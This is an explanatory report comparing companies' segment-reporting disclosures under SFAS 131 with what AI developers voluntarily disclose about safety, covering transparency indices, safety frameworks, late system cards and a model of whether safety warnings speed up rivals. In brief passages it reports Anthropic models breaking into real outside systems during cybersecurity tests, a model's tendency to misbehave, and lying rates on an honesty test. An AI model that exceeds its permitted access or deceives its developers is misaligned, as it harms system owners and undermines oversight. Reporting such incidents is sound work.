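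Bens and colleagues could test managers' reasons for merging segments across many companies because the companies had already given the necessary details to an authority in confidence. The SEC can do something similar for a single company. Alfonso and colleagues report that SEC staff have a few times asked for every report the chief operating decision maker received, when the published segments did not seem to match how the company was run. The staff can then make the company correct its accounts without publishing the internal reports.

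The Census Bureau collects answers for statistics and cannot use them to punish a company, so companies have less reason to distort their answers. The SEC can act against a particular company, but managers know this when they decide what goes into the chief executive's reports.

An AI developer that withholds a safety test result because competitors or attackers could use it is in much the same position as the company with businesses A and B. The result may describe an effective safeguard that others would copy, or a safeguard that failed. An authority that received the full results confidentially could tell which, provided it also knew which tests the developer had run.

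## What happened when segment rules were tightened?

Most American companies first applied SFAS 131 to their accounts for 1998. Researchers used the restated figures for 1997 to study managers' motives and to see what the rule itself changed. Companies whose segments stayed the same served as a rough comparison group.

### New segments and hidden losses

Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, compared the restated figures with the originals for 2,999 companies. They left out companies whose restated totals also reflected some other change, such as Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas.

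| Same companies, same year | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting more than one segment | 664 (22%) | 1,207 (40%) |
| Average number of segments | 1.41 | 1.79 |
| Average number of loss-making segments | 0.20 | 0.29 |

After the change, 543 companies that had reported one segment reported several, and none went from several to one. The number of loss-making segments rose by 45%, while the total number of segments rose by 27%. We would expect this if companies had previously combined loss-making businesses with profitable ones. Another 1,792 companies, 60% of the sample, still reported a single segment, and many of them presumably had only one business.

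### Better forecasts and lower valuations

Analysts forecast earnings more accurately for companies whose segments had changed. Their average error fell from 2.41% of the share price to 1.94%, while the error for other companies rose slightly. After adjusting for size and other differences between companies, Berger and Hann estimated the relative improvement at 0.91% of the share price, or about 46 cents on a $50 share. Revenue forecasts did not clearly improve, perhaps because analysts already knew roughly how much each business sold.

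The new figures worked less well in a simple formula. Berger and Hann projected each segment's sales from its industry's expected growth and assumed that the segment's profit margin would stay the same. For companies that now reported more segments, the new data made the formula's revenue forecasts slightly more accurate but its earnings forecasts less accurate. Berger and Hann suggest that the earnings forecasts may have worsened because SFAS 131 does not define segment profit. An analyst can ask a company how it measures profit, but the formula used every figure as reported.

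Share prices also had not fully reflected the information in the new segments. Berger and Hann calculated that someone who had seen the new figures a year early, before they became public, would have earned 14% more than on comparable shares by buying shares in companies whose prospects looked better under those figures and betting against companies whose prospects looked worse. Practically all the gain came from the bets against companies, so the information investors lacked was mostly bad news.

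The valuation of diversified companies changed too. Berger and Hann measured this by estimating what each segment would be worth as an independent company. Suppose a company has one segment with sales of 100, in an industry where companies are typically worth their annual sales, and another with sales of 200, in an industry where they are typically worth half their annual sales. As independent companies, the segments would be worth 200 in total, so if the whole company is worth 170, it trades at a discount of 15%.

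Before the change, companies that would later reveal several segments already traded at a discount of about 7% relative to companies with a single business, so investors apparently suspected some of the truth. After the change, the discount grew to about 20%, close to the 16% for companies that had reported several segments all along. The discount may have grown because the new figures exposed poor management or because competitors could now use them, but this study cannot separate the two explanations.

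Some managers seem to have changed their behaviour. Berger and Hann estimated how much companies were using cash from one segment to fund investment in another. Companies whose new segments revealed more of this cross-subsidy cut it more in the following year. This would have benefited shareholders if the money had been going to weak businesses. But Berger and Hann acknowledge that managers could also have made the subsidy look smaller by moving costs between segments.

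### Did large companies reveal more?

Counting segments is a poor way to judge how the tighter rules affected companies that already reported several. The industrial gas company Air Products, for example, told the FASB that the proposed standard would reduce its segments from four to three. Companies that already reported several segments matter a great deal to investors, because their average market value was about four times that of the companies that moved from one segment to several.

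In *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits*, Ettredge, Kwon and colleagues (2006) measured the gap in profit margin between each of these companies' best and worst segments. Combining unlike businesses in one segment shrinks this gap. The median gap grew from 16.5 percentage points in 1994–1996 to 24 points in 1998–2000. The average gap also grew among companies that had reported six or more segments, even though they now reported fewer. These companies seem to have stopped combining such different businesses.

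The businesses' actual profits might have diverged in those years, which included the dot-com boom. To check, Ettredge and colleagues measured how much profits varied among single-business companies in the same industries. The profit differences that diversified companies reported between their segments tracked this benchmark more closely after SFAS 131 than before, so better reporting probably explains at least part of the increase in those differences.

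However, companies with unusually high profits and companies in concentrated industries still reported smaller gaps than others. The paper's conclusion refers to a "decreased effect" of competitive concerns, but its estimates show no significant change. The concentration measure comes from Compustat and has the weaknesses described earlier, though the result for high profits does not depend on it. SFAS 131 therefore made companies disclose more in general, but those with the most to protect from competitors still disclosed less than the rest.

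### What companies left out

SFAS 14 required companies to report profit by region as well as by industry. Under SFAS 131, a company organised by product has to give only limited figures by country, such as revenue. Suppose a food company earns 80 at home and loses 30 abroad. Investors would have seen both results under SFAS 14, but under SFAS 131 they may see only how the total profit of 50 divides between snacks and drinks.

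Berger and Hann mention in passing that many companies stopped reporting geographic information. Their comparison left out regions, and they accept that including them might have shown a smaller improvement. Some companies divided their segments by both product and region. PepsiCo's 1997 figures under the new standard, for example, split its snacks and its soft drinks into North American and international segments.

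Companies also left out many of the items that SFAS 131 lists for each segment. Cheng and Wang's *Hidden Figures* studied American companies with several segments from 2000 to 2020 and found that they omitted a given mandated item about half the time.

| Figure for each segment | Status before the 2023 amendment | How often companies omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | Mandated, with a condition | 20.5% |
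| Depreciation | Mandated, with a condition | 22.4% |
| Capital spending | Mandated, with a condition | 30.7% |
| Special items, such as one-off charges | Mandated, with a condition | 57.2% |
| Cost of goods sold | Voluntary | 71.5% |
| Total costs | Voluntary | 88% |

The overall figure of one half probably overstates the problem. Cheng and Wang counted six alternative measures of profit as six mandated items, although a company has to report only one. They say that counting them as one makes no material difference to their results. Their data come from Compustat's segment database, which has gaps. Liu and colleagues found no 2017 entry there for the pipeline company Kinder Morgan, although its annual report contained segment information.

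Voluntary disclosure did not make up for what the rules left out. The FASB had dropped segment research spending and liabilities from its requirements, partly because of worries about competitors. Boeing published both anyway in its 1997 accounts, but Cheng and Wang found that companies left out voluntary items about 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues' results are slightly more encouraging, with 41 of 90 randomly sampled annual reports from large companies giving some further breakdown within a segment. Adobe, for instance, breaks down its Digital Media segment into products such as Creative Cloud. Databases usually miss these details, so studies that rely on them may understate what companies volunteer.

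### Why omissions are hard to challenge

Companies must report most mandated items only if the chief operating decision maker reviews the figure or regularly receives it. A company can therefore leave out capital spending by segment without breaking the rule if its chief executive never looks at it. When the figure is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the chief executive ignores it or the company is hiding it.

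In 2017 Alphabet gave only five figures for each of its two segments, Google and "Other Bets", and the SEC asked what its executives reviewed. Alphabet replied that Larry Page, then its chief executive and chief operating decision maker, received weekly summaries of revenue and operating profit and did not use asset figures to assess the segments. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, saw more detailed figures, but the rule did not cover them because he was not the chief operating decision maker. All this may well have been true, but a company that wanted to hide the figures could have given the same answer.

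To test whether the missing items mattered, Cheng and Wang looked at how quickly share prices reacted to industry news. Suppose good news raises the share prices of companies that make only food ingredients. The share price of a conglomerate with an ingredients business should also rise, by an amount that depends on the size and profitability of that business. If investors lack those figures, the conglomerate's share price may take longer to adjust.

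The share prices of conglomerates that omitted the most mandated items did react late. An investor who traded on the delay would have earned an extra 1.06% a month. Cheng and Wang found no significant delay linked to omissions at companies with capable managers, strong outside oversight or little to fear from competitors. At those companies, the missing figures may have been unimportant. At the others, managers were either hiding useful figures or failing to look at them, and shareholders should worry about both.

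Requiring companies to explain omissions may reduce them. After the FASB moved SFAS 131 into its codified rulebook in 2009, a company that gave no asset figure for a segment had to say so and give the reason. Companies with more to protect from competitors then omitted fewer items, and the delay before their share prices reflected new information shrank more than it did for other companies. But 2009 was also a year of financial crisis, so the new wording may not explain all of the change.

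### Did disclosure hurt profits?

The FASB received 220 letters about its 1996 draft of the standard. Investors and other users of accounts favoured the draft, but most of the managers who wrote opposed it. Matrix Service, an industrial contractor, complained that publishing its margins in such detail "would virtually disclose our entire pricing structure to our competition". Managers had given similar warnings before SFAS 14 in the 1970s. According to Ettredge and colleagues, the managers who wrote did not acknowledge that they might gain from seeing their competitors' figures.

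The FASB changed the conditions for merging segments, added size tests and removed some of the proposed disclosures. These concessions made the standard cheaper for companies to follow, but the merging conditions and size tests also gave managers more ways to avoid reporting a business separately.

Zhou's finding that margins fell applies to companies that had objected, or whose industry associations had. Ettredge and colleagues report that another study by Berger and Hann found only slight signs of falling profits among the wider group of companies that had to report more segments. That study may have ended before competitors had time to respond, or the new segments may have had much the same margins as the old ones. These results suggest that disclosure harmed a minority of companies, many of which had expected it, and did little harm to most of the others.

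### What the SEC has done about it

The SEC usually starts with a comment letter asking a company to explain or correct its accounts. Its staff began sending letters to the truck maker PACCAR in May 2009 about several matters, including its segments. PACCAR reported its trucks and spare parts as a single segment. In a complaint filed in June 2013, the SEC (2013) alleged that parts should have been a separate segment since at least 2008.

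The evidence that PACCAR ran parts as a separate business was unusually clear. The parts division had its own headquarters, managers and accounts, and the chief operating decision maker reviewed its results every month. PACCAR's board received slides titled "Earnings by Segment" that showed parts separately. For 2009, PACCAR told investors that trucks, parts and its smaller businesses had together earned $68 million before tax. Internal documents showed a profit of $542 million on parts and a loss of $474 million on everything else, before certain shared costs were allocated.

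A competitor in spare parts would have liked to know about the profit, and a shareholder about the loss. In its complaint, the SEC blamed weak internal controls and did not allege that PACCAR was trying to hide either. PACCAR had published the sales and gross margin of its parts business since 2009, so careful readers had some idea of how profitable it was.

PACCAR settled for $225,000 without admitting or denying the charges, according to Transport Topics' *Paccar to Pay $225,000 Accounting Fine, SEC Says*. The penalty also covered errors in its reporting of loans and cash flows, but was less than 0.05% of its 2009 parts profit. A fine of that size would not deter a company that seriously feared its competitors. The process was also slow. According to the complaint, PACCAR left the segment out until the third quarter of 2012, more than three years after the first letter.

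The case against the food company Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM) was about false segment figures, not a missing segment. In January 2026, ADM agreed to pay a $40 million civil penalty over allegations that it had inflated the profits of its Nutrition segment. It neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2026). DTN's *ADM Pays $40 Million in SEC Settlement* (2026) puts the overstatement at 9.2% of the segment's annual operating profit.

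The alleged method relied partly on sales between ADM's own segments. If another segment sells Nutrition an ingredient for $90 when the market price is $100, Nutrition's profit rises by $10 and the other segment's falls by $10. ADM's total profit stays the same, so an investor who checked the segments against the company's total would find nothing wrong.

Two former executives settled alongside ADM, but the SEC sued ADM's former finance chief, Vikram Luthar, for fraud. The SEC's *Vikram Luthar* (2026) alleges that he directed improper adjustments so that the Nutrition segment would meet profit targets ADM had promoted to investors. The Justice Department closed its investigation of ADM without criminal charges, according to Country Guide's *ADM to pay $40 million in U.S. SEC settlement, avoids criminal charges* (2026).

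ADM's penalty was almost 180 times PACCAR's. The cases differ in many ways, and the main difference is that the SEC accused ADM of fraud but PACCAR only of reporting and control failures. Still, a manager who compared them would conclude that leaving a segment out is much safer than publishing a false figure for it.

### What the 2023 amendment can add

Most of the known gains from SFAS 131 came from the rule itself rather than its enforcement. Hundreds of companies reported new segments in their first accounts under it, and analysts' forecasts improved soon afterwards. Enforcement mattered in some cases, such as PACCAR's, and the possibility of an SEC letter may have encouraged other companies to comply, though nobody has measured that effect for this rule. But investors lost some information about regions, and they still did not get many of the figures that the standard lists.

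The 2023 amendment could improve disclosure a good deal, because it covers the costs that companies had mostly been withholding. But as with the older list, what a company must disclose depends on what its chief operating decision maker regularly receives. Christine Botosan, who co-wrote the 2005 study of single-segment companies, voted against the amendment as a member of the FASB. She argued that companies could tailor the chief operating decision maker's reports to get the public disclosures they wanted.

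There is still little evidence on the results, because most companies have published only two sets of annual accounts under the amendment. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Deloitte, which found that companies present the new information in different ways, depending on their internal reports. That makes it hard to compare costs across companies.

Language models may make it easier to find out which companies started publishing segment costs after 2023. Liu and colleagues used one to extract segment data from 7,653 annual reports that large American companies filed between 2000 and 2025. In checks on three random samples, it got 91% to 97% of the main segment figures right, and 77% to 88% of the more detailed figures within segments. To find out which companies should have started publishing these costs, researchers would also need to know what the chief operating decision maker received.

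## What do AI developers disclose when no law compels them?

American AI developers published system cards, safety frameworks and reports on misuse for several years before any law required them. If they respond to the same pressures as companies reporting segments, we should expect the following:

- They publish good capability results, which attract customers and investors.
- They withhold training data and methods, which competitors could copy.
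- They delay unfavourable safety results, merge them with better ones or describe them vaguely.
- They leave some tests undone, because a developer with no result has nothing to hide.
- They disclose less as competition grows.

The available data support the first two predictions well and the rest only in part.

### Capability results and training data

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, giving one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. 34 items concern the resources used to build the company's main model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it. They finished this third edition of the index before California's law took effect in January 2026, so it mostly describes voluntary disclosure.

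| Information | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Computing used in the final training run | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Sources of licensed training data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

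Eight companies published capability results at release but no risk results. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue over it. Even the capability results are hard to check. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being very capable, and no company adequately disclosed how often this happened. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the capability tests.

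Companies were most secretive about training data. They scored an average of 15% for disclosing its size, languages, subjects and availability to outsiders. Midjourney and Mistral got none of the 34 points for resources, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got three or fewer each. Competition and copyright are both obvious reasons. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, so a developer might keep its data sources secret even if no competitor cared about them.

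IBM got all 34 points, which shows that a company can choose to disclose this information. But IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, so its disclosures probably revealed little that a frontier developer could use. Developers disclosed the least about training compute for the models that outsiders believe used the most of it, as we would expect if proprietary costs discouraged disclosure.

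### What the safety grades measure

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on their safety practices, using public evidence and survey answers up to June 3, 2026. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, and the overall grade averages the six. These are the overall grades and those for the three areas closest to risk reporting:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
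|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | D− | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got their best grades for sharing information. All three got their worst grades for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that category.

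The grades partly reflect the priorities of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Its indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether the company's leaders endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or has good ones but discloses little about them.

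### Promises and thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Seven of the nine companies in the index signed. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one, but Z.ai and Mistral had not. Developers had disclosed less about an earlier promise to the Biden administration to protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues cite a study that found that 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about this by the end of 2024.

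Publishing a framework is a fairly easy promise to keep, because the developer decides what to put in it. The Future of Life Institute found that thresholds in the published frameworks were "rarely quantitative", so outsiders could not tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Here are some examples, precise and imprecise:

| Framework | Threshold | How precise is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | It aims to tell governments about an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety" | Google decides what is material and whether its safeguards are enough |
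| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical weapons | It names the user and the weapon, but not how much help is meaningful |
| xAI, August 2025 | A model answers "less than 1 out of 20" restricted questions | Anyone with the questions could check it |

A numerical threshold can still be lax. In the same framework, xAI also required a lying rate below 50% on a test of honesty called MASK. The Future of Life Institute judged xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release.

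Vague thresholds, like vague risk factors, can be honest, because researchers don't know what score on a biology test would show that a model could help someone cause an epidemic. But Google could promise to notify a government within a week despite that uncertainty.

Vagueness is also common outside the frontier developers. For the non-profit Partnership on AI, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, reviewed the formal reports of 25 technology companies and 25 others. They read more than 200 financial, sustainability and AI reports, using the latest available on July 31, 2025, and recorded whether each company covered a topic at all:

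| Topic | Share of the 50 companies covering it |
|---|---|
| Risk of breaking laws or regulations | 84% |
| Cyberattacks, data loss and system failures | 80% |
| Fairness and bias | 64% |
| Effects on workers | 32% |
| Risks and opportunities from customers' use of AI | 30% |
| Effects on national or global security | 6% |

Allison-Hope and colleagues found that companies were much more likely to discuss dangers to themselves than dangers to national security. The companies' reports also lacked quantitative metrics and did not disclose the risks of specific models, so a reader could learn that AI might expose a company to lawsuits but not which system was likely to cause them. The review left out ordinary websites, where companies may give more detail. Many of the 50 companies use AI but don't develop it, so national security may not be relevant to them.

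### Late cards and missing tests

Several developers released important models in 2025 before publishing a safety document, or without publishing one at all:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card. It said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need one.
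- xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published a model card on August 20. In the meantime, an adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

Google and OpenAI both relied on their own definitions of which releases need a card. A developer that promises a card for every frontier model still decides which models are "frontier" and when an experiment becomes a release, much as a chief executive influences what counts as an operating segment. Their explanations may have been sincere, since GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model and a full card for every minor release would take a lot of work. But calling a model "experimental" does not change its risks, and hundreds of thousands of people may use it.

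Late cards alone do not show that developers were hiding bad results, because a company in a hurry may also finish its paperwork late. To test for concealment, a researcher would need to know when each developer had its results and whether it took longer to publish the worse ones. No outsider has this information for AI, so researchers have no equivalent of the Census records that let them study merged segments.

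Some indirect evidence suggests that developers merge their disclosures about different risks. Wan and colleagues found that eight companies listed the safeguards trained into their models, but only five of them said which risk each safeguard addressed. Readers of the other three lists could not tell whether a particular risk had several safeguards or none.

Developers do not seem to have run some tests at all. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the main model it assessed. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it without, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helps. These trials probably give the most direct evidence of whether a model helps amateurs make weapons, but they are slow and expensive, which may explain their absence better than a wish to avoid bad news.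 Reviewers also found no data on Grok's ability to automate AI research, and little or nothing to assess in the risk testing of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The timing of a test matters too. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after it had been widely used inside the company. If the testers had found a serious problem, OpenAI's staff would already have been exposed to it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, so it may look worse than companies that said nothing.

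### Has competition made developers more secretive?

The average score in the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. These are the scores of the five largest companies that appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
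| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index and in how Wan and colleagues collected information. They replaced 55 of the 100 items, kept only nine unchanged and made some of the others stricter. In 2024 all 14 companies prepared their own reports, which let them reveal things they had never published. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. The companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't.

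However, some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs published its model's computing use, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies' scores also moved in opposite directions, although all of them faced the same new questions. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, to 18, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

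This evidence doesn't separate the effect of competition from other changes in the industry. Developers' changes to their safety pledges are a better sign of competitive pressure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents these changes as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

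However, a pledge to pause restricts a developer far more than a promise to publish does. Over the same period, these four companies and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks. So competition seems to have weakened what developers promise to do more clearly than it has reduced what they disclose about safety.

### Does partial disclosure help users?

If developers volunteer little beyond capability scores, users must choose between models on incomplete information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in an experiment with 330 people, reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a patch of skin looked cancerous. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems.

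Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw accuracy scores from a test, which were high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. Those high-scoring bad systems had poor training data, so they failed in use. A final group saw both the accuracy scores and the quality of the training data, which let them identify every bad system.

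The value of the accuracy score depends on how many bad systems there are. Good systems are right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. If six out of ten systems are bad, a participant who picks one at random gets a right answer 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45% of the time. Accuracy scores let the participant rule out four of the bad systems, which leaves four good and two bad and raises the chance of a right answer to 65%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so in this case relying on the AI beats working alone only when participants have the scores.

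| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a right answer, picking at random | The same, using accuracy scores | Actual gain in right answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Accuracy scores helped participants choose better systems, but did not change how often they used AI. In a market with nine bad systems, the scores helped little, because three of the four systems that looked good were bad. Participants who saw full information in that market got about three more right answers per ten decisions than those who saw only names. Even so, they handed just 58% of their decisions to AI, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time.

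This suggests that favourable results are worth having even if developers publish nothing else, provided that most products are sound. But Erlei and colleagues tested only buyers. The researchers decided what to disclose, and every score was true. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, and bore the consequences of their own mistakes. Someone choosing a chatbot by its capability score gets no such feedback about whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon.

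### Bad news that developers published anyway

Anthropic's system cards are hard to reconcile with the predictions, because the cards are long and include unflattering results, such as Opus 5.5's weak refusals and the raised estimate of catastrophic risk. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also credited Alibaba Cloud with being more open than its peers about its model's tendency to misbehave, although Alibaba had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

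Incident reports are a stronger test of the prediction that companies publish favourable news, because it matters whose failure they describe. OpenAI published nine reports between February 2024 and February 2026 on people who misused its models, including spies and propagandists, and Anthropic published three in 2025. These reports are useful to defenders, but they also present the developer as the one who caught the culprit, so they fit the prediction better than you would expect from reports about misuse.

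Between July and September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its own models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed them even though the blame lay with Anthropic and its models, and even though it was a few months away from selling shares to the public. Anthropic probably had no legal duty to tell the public, because California's duty to report incidents mainly covers death, injury and models that deceive their developers, and nobody was hurt as far as the public accounts show.

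Anthropic may still have had selfish reasons for disclosing the break-ins. The owners of the systems could have discovered them and announced them first, which would have looked much worse. Investors could also have sued if Anthropic had sold them shares without disclosing the incidents. But a company that only wanted to limit the damage could have waited for the prospectus and described the incidents in a sentence or two.

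Developers also share some bad news privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026, the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident were involved. This confidential channel may work well, but the public cannot tell how many problems the companies shared or how serious they were. In a review of 13 model developers, Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure, which it thinks cannot replace public reporting.

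### Why disclose anything?

Customer demand explains some of the pattern. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. IBM cites both when it advertises its models as trustworthy. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39. Customer demand is also a poor explanation for detailed reports on pathogens, which few customers can use.

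Publicity also affects what companies disclose. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies supplied corrections and new information that raised the average score by almost 10 points. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, an index can lead companies to answer easy questions but not to publish information that would seriously harm their interests.

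The prospect of regulation probably explains much of the recent work on safety frameworks, which developers updated as American and European deadlines approached. Google, for example, added harmful manipulation to its framework, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists the same risk. Companies that signed the code scored 11 points higher in the transparency index than those that did not. This is weak evidence that the code changed anything, because the code came out midway through the scoring and more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Coming laws cannot explain the system cards that developers published in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what the laws would require.

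Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* argues that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The gap between IBM's and xAI's scores, 95 and 14, partly supports this, but a company's priorities may themselves depend on what it sells and to whom.

Anthropic publishes its own failures in detail. Conviction is the most natural explanation, though candour also has commercial value for a company that has built its brand on safety. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause when keeping it might have meant falling behind. People inside the company may well believe in openness and still disclose less when disclosure would hurt the business.

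## Can a published safety warning speed up a rival?

A company usually worries that competitors will use the facts it discloses, such as a profit margin or a manufacturing method. An AI developer can suffer a proprietary cost (competitive harm from disclosure) even when it discloses nothing a competitor could copy. A model generally has to be capable before it can be dangerous, so proof that a model is dangerous suggests that its developer is ahead. A competitor that learns this may hurry to catch up and take less care.

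### The Mythos Preview warning

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to eleven partners and over 40 other organisations so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

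Competitors could also learn a lot about Anthropic's progress from the warning. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from training specifically to hack, so competitors could infer that the model was better at many other tasks too.

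Anthropic withheld most of the technical details because over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet. For some flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, which lets it prove later that it already had the document without revealing the contents now. Withholding the details kept the flaws from attackers but didn't hide Anthropic's progress.

OpenAI's next moves could look like a reaction. On April 14 it expanded its programme for security professionals and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Willison (2026) said this appeared to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, and by May 7 testing suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

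But the timing does not show that the warning caused any of this. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) does not mention Anthropic, and presents the April 14 expansion as the next step in a programme that began in February. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the warning. That is almost certainly too little time to train a frontier model, so at most the warning brought the release forward. Fortune (2026) attributed OpenAI's pace to competition for business customers.

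Competitors also knew about Mythos before the warning. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left in a public data store. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". If OpenAI did hurry, it could have been reacting to the leak.

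Ding gives a clearer example of a developer responding to news of someone else's progress, though the news was not a safety warning. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### Why the rival accelerates only some of the time

Ding models one lab and one rival. The lab knows whether it has proof that its model is dangerous, whether its research is advanced, and how much a report would cost to prepare. The rival sees only whether the lab publishes a warning. The warning proves the danger but does not directly reveal how advanced the lab's research is. Defenders also see the warning and take precautions, such as patching software.

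In Ding's numerical example, 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced labs. A rival that accelerates after a warning gains 4 if the lab that issued it is advanced, because the lab has a valuable lead to close, and loses 6 if it is not. Accelerating is therefore worthwhile only if at least 60% of warnings come from advanced labs, since 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6.

The lab gains 4 from reporting, including its own benefit from a lower risk of an accident and any outside reward. If the rival accelerates, an advanced lab loses 3 and any other lab loses 1, because an advanced lab has a bigger lead to lose. The lab's preparation cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. If the rival accelerates with probability x, an advanced lab reports when this cost is below 4 − 3x, and any other lab reports when it is below 4 − x.

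| How often the rival accelerates after a warning | Advanced labs report | Other labs report | Share of warnings from advanced labs | Rival's average gain from accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 33% | 70% | +1.0 |
| 61% of the time | 18% | 28% | 60% | 0 |
| Always | 8% | 25% | 44% | −1.6 |

In the only stable outcome with warnings, the rival sometimes accelerates after a warning and sometimes doesn't. If it never accelerated, most warnings would come from advanced labs, so it would want to start. If it always accelerated, so many advanced labs would keep quiet that acceleration would no longer be worthwhile. The rival doesn't have to choose at random, because in another version of the model, rivals have different costs of acceleration, so some accelerate and others don't.

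In the example, 80% of tests find no danger, so a rival that hears nothing from a lab cannot conclude that the lab is hiding one. The rival therefore keeps to its planned pace.

### When rewards for warning backfire

In the example, defenders' precautions lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that accelerates after a dangerous finding raises it by 4. If the rival accelerates 61% of the time, a warning adds 2.4 points of risk on average and removes 3, so it still helps slightly. If the rival always accelerates, each warning raises the risk by 1 point.

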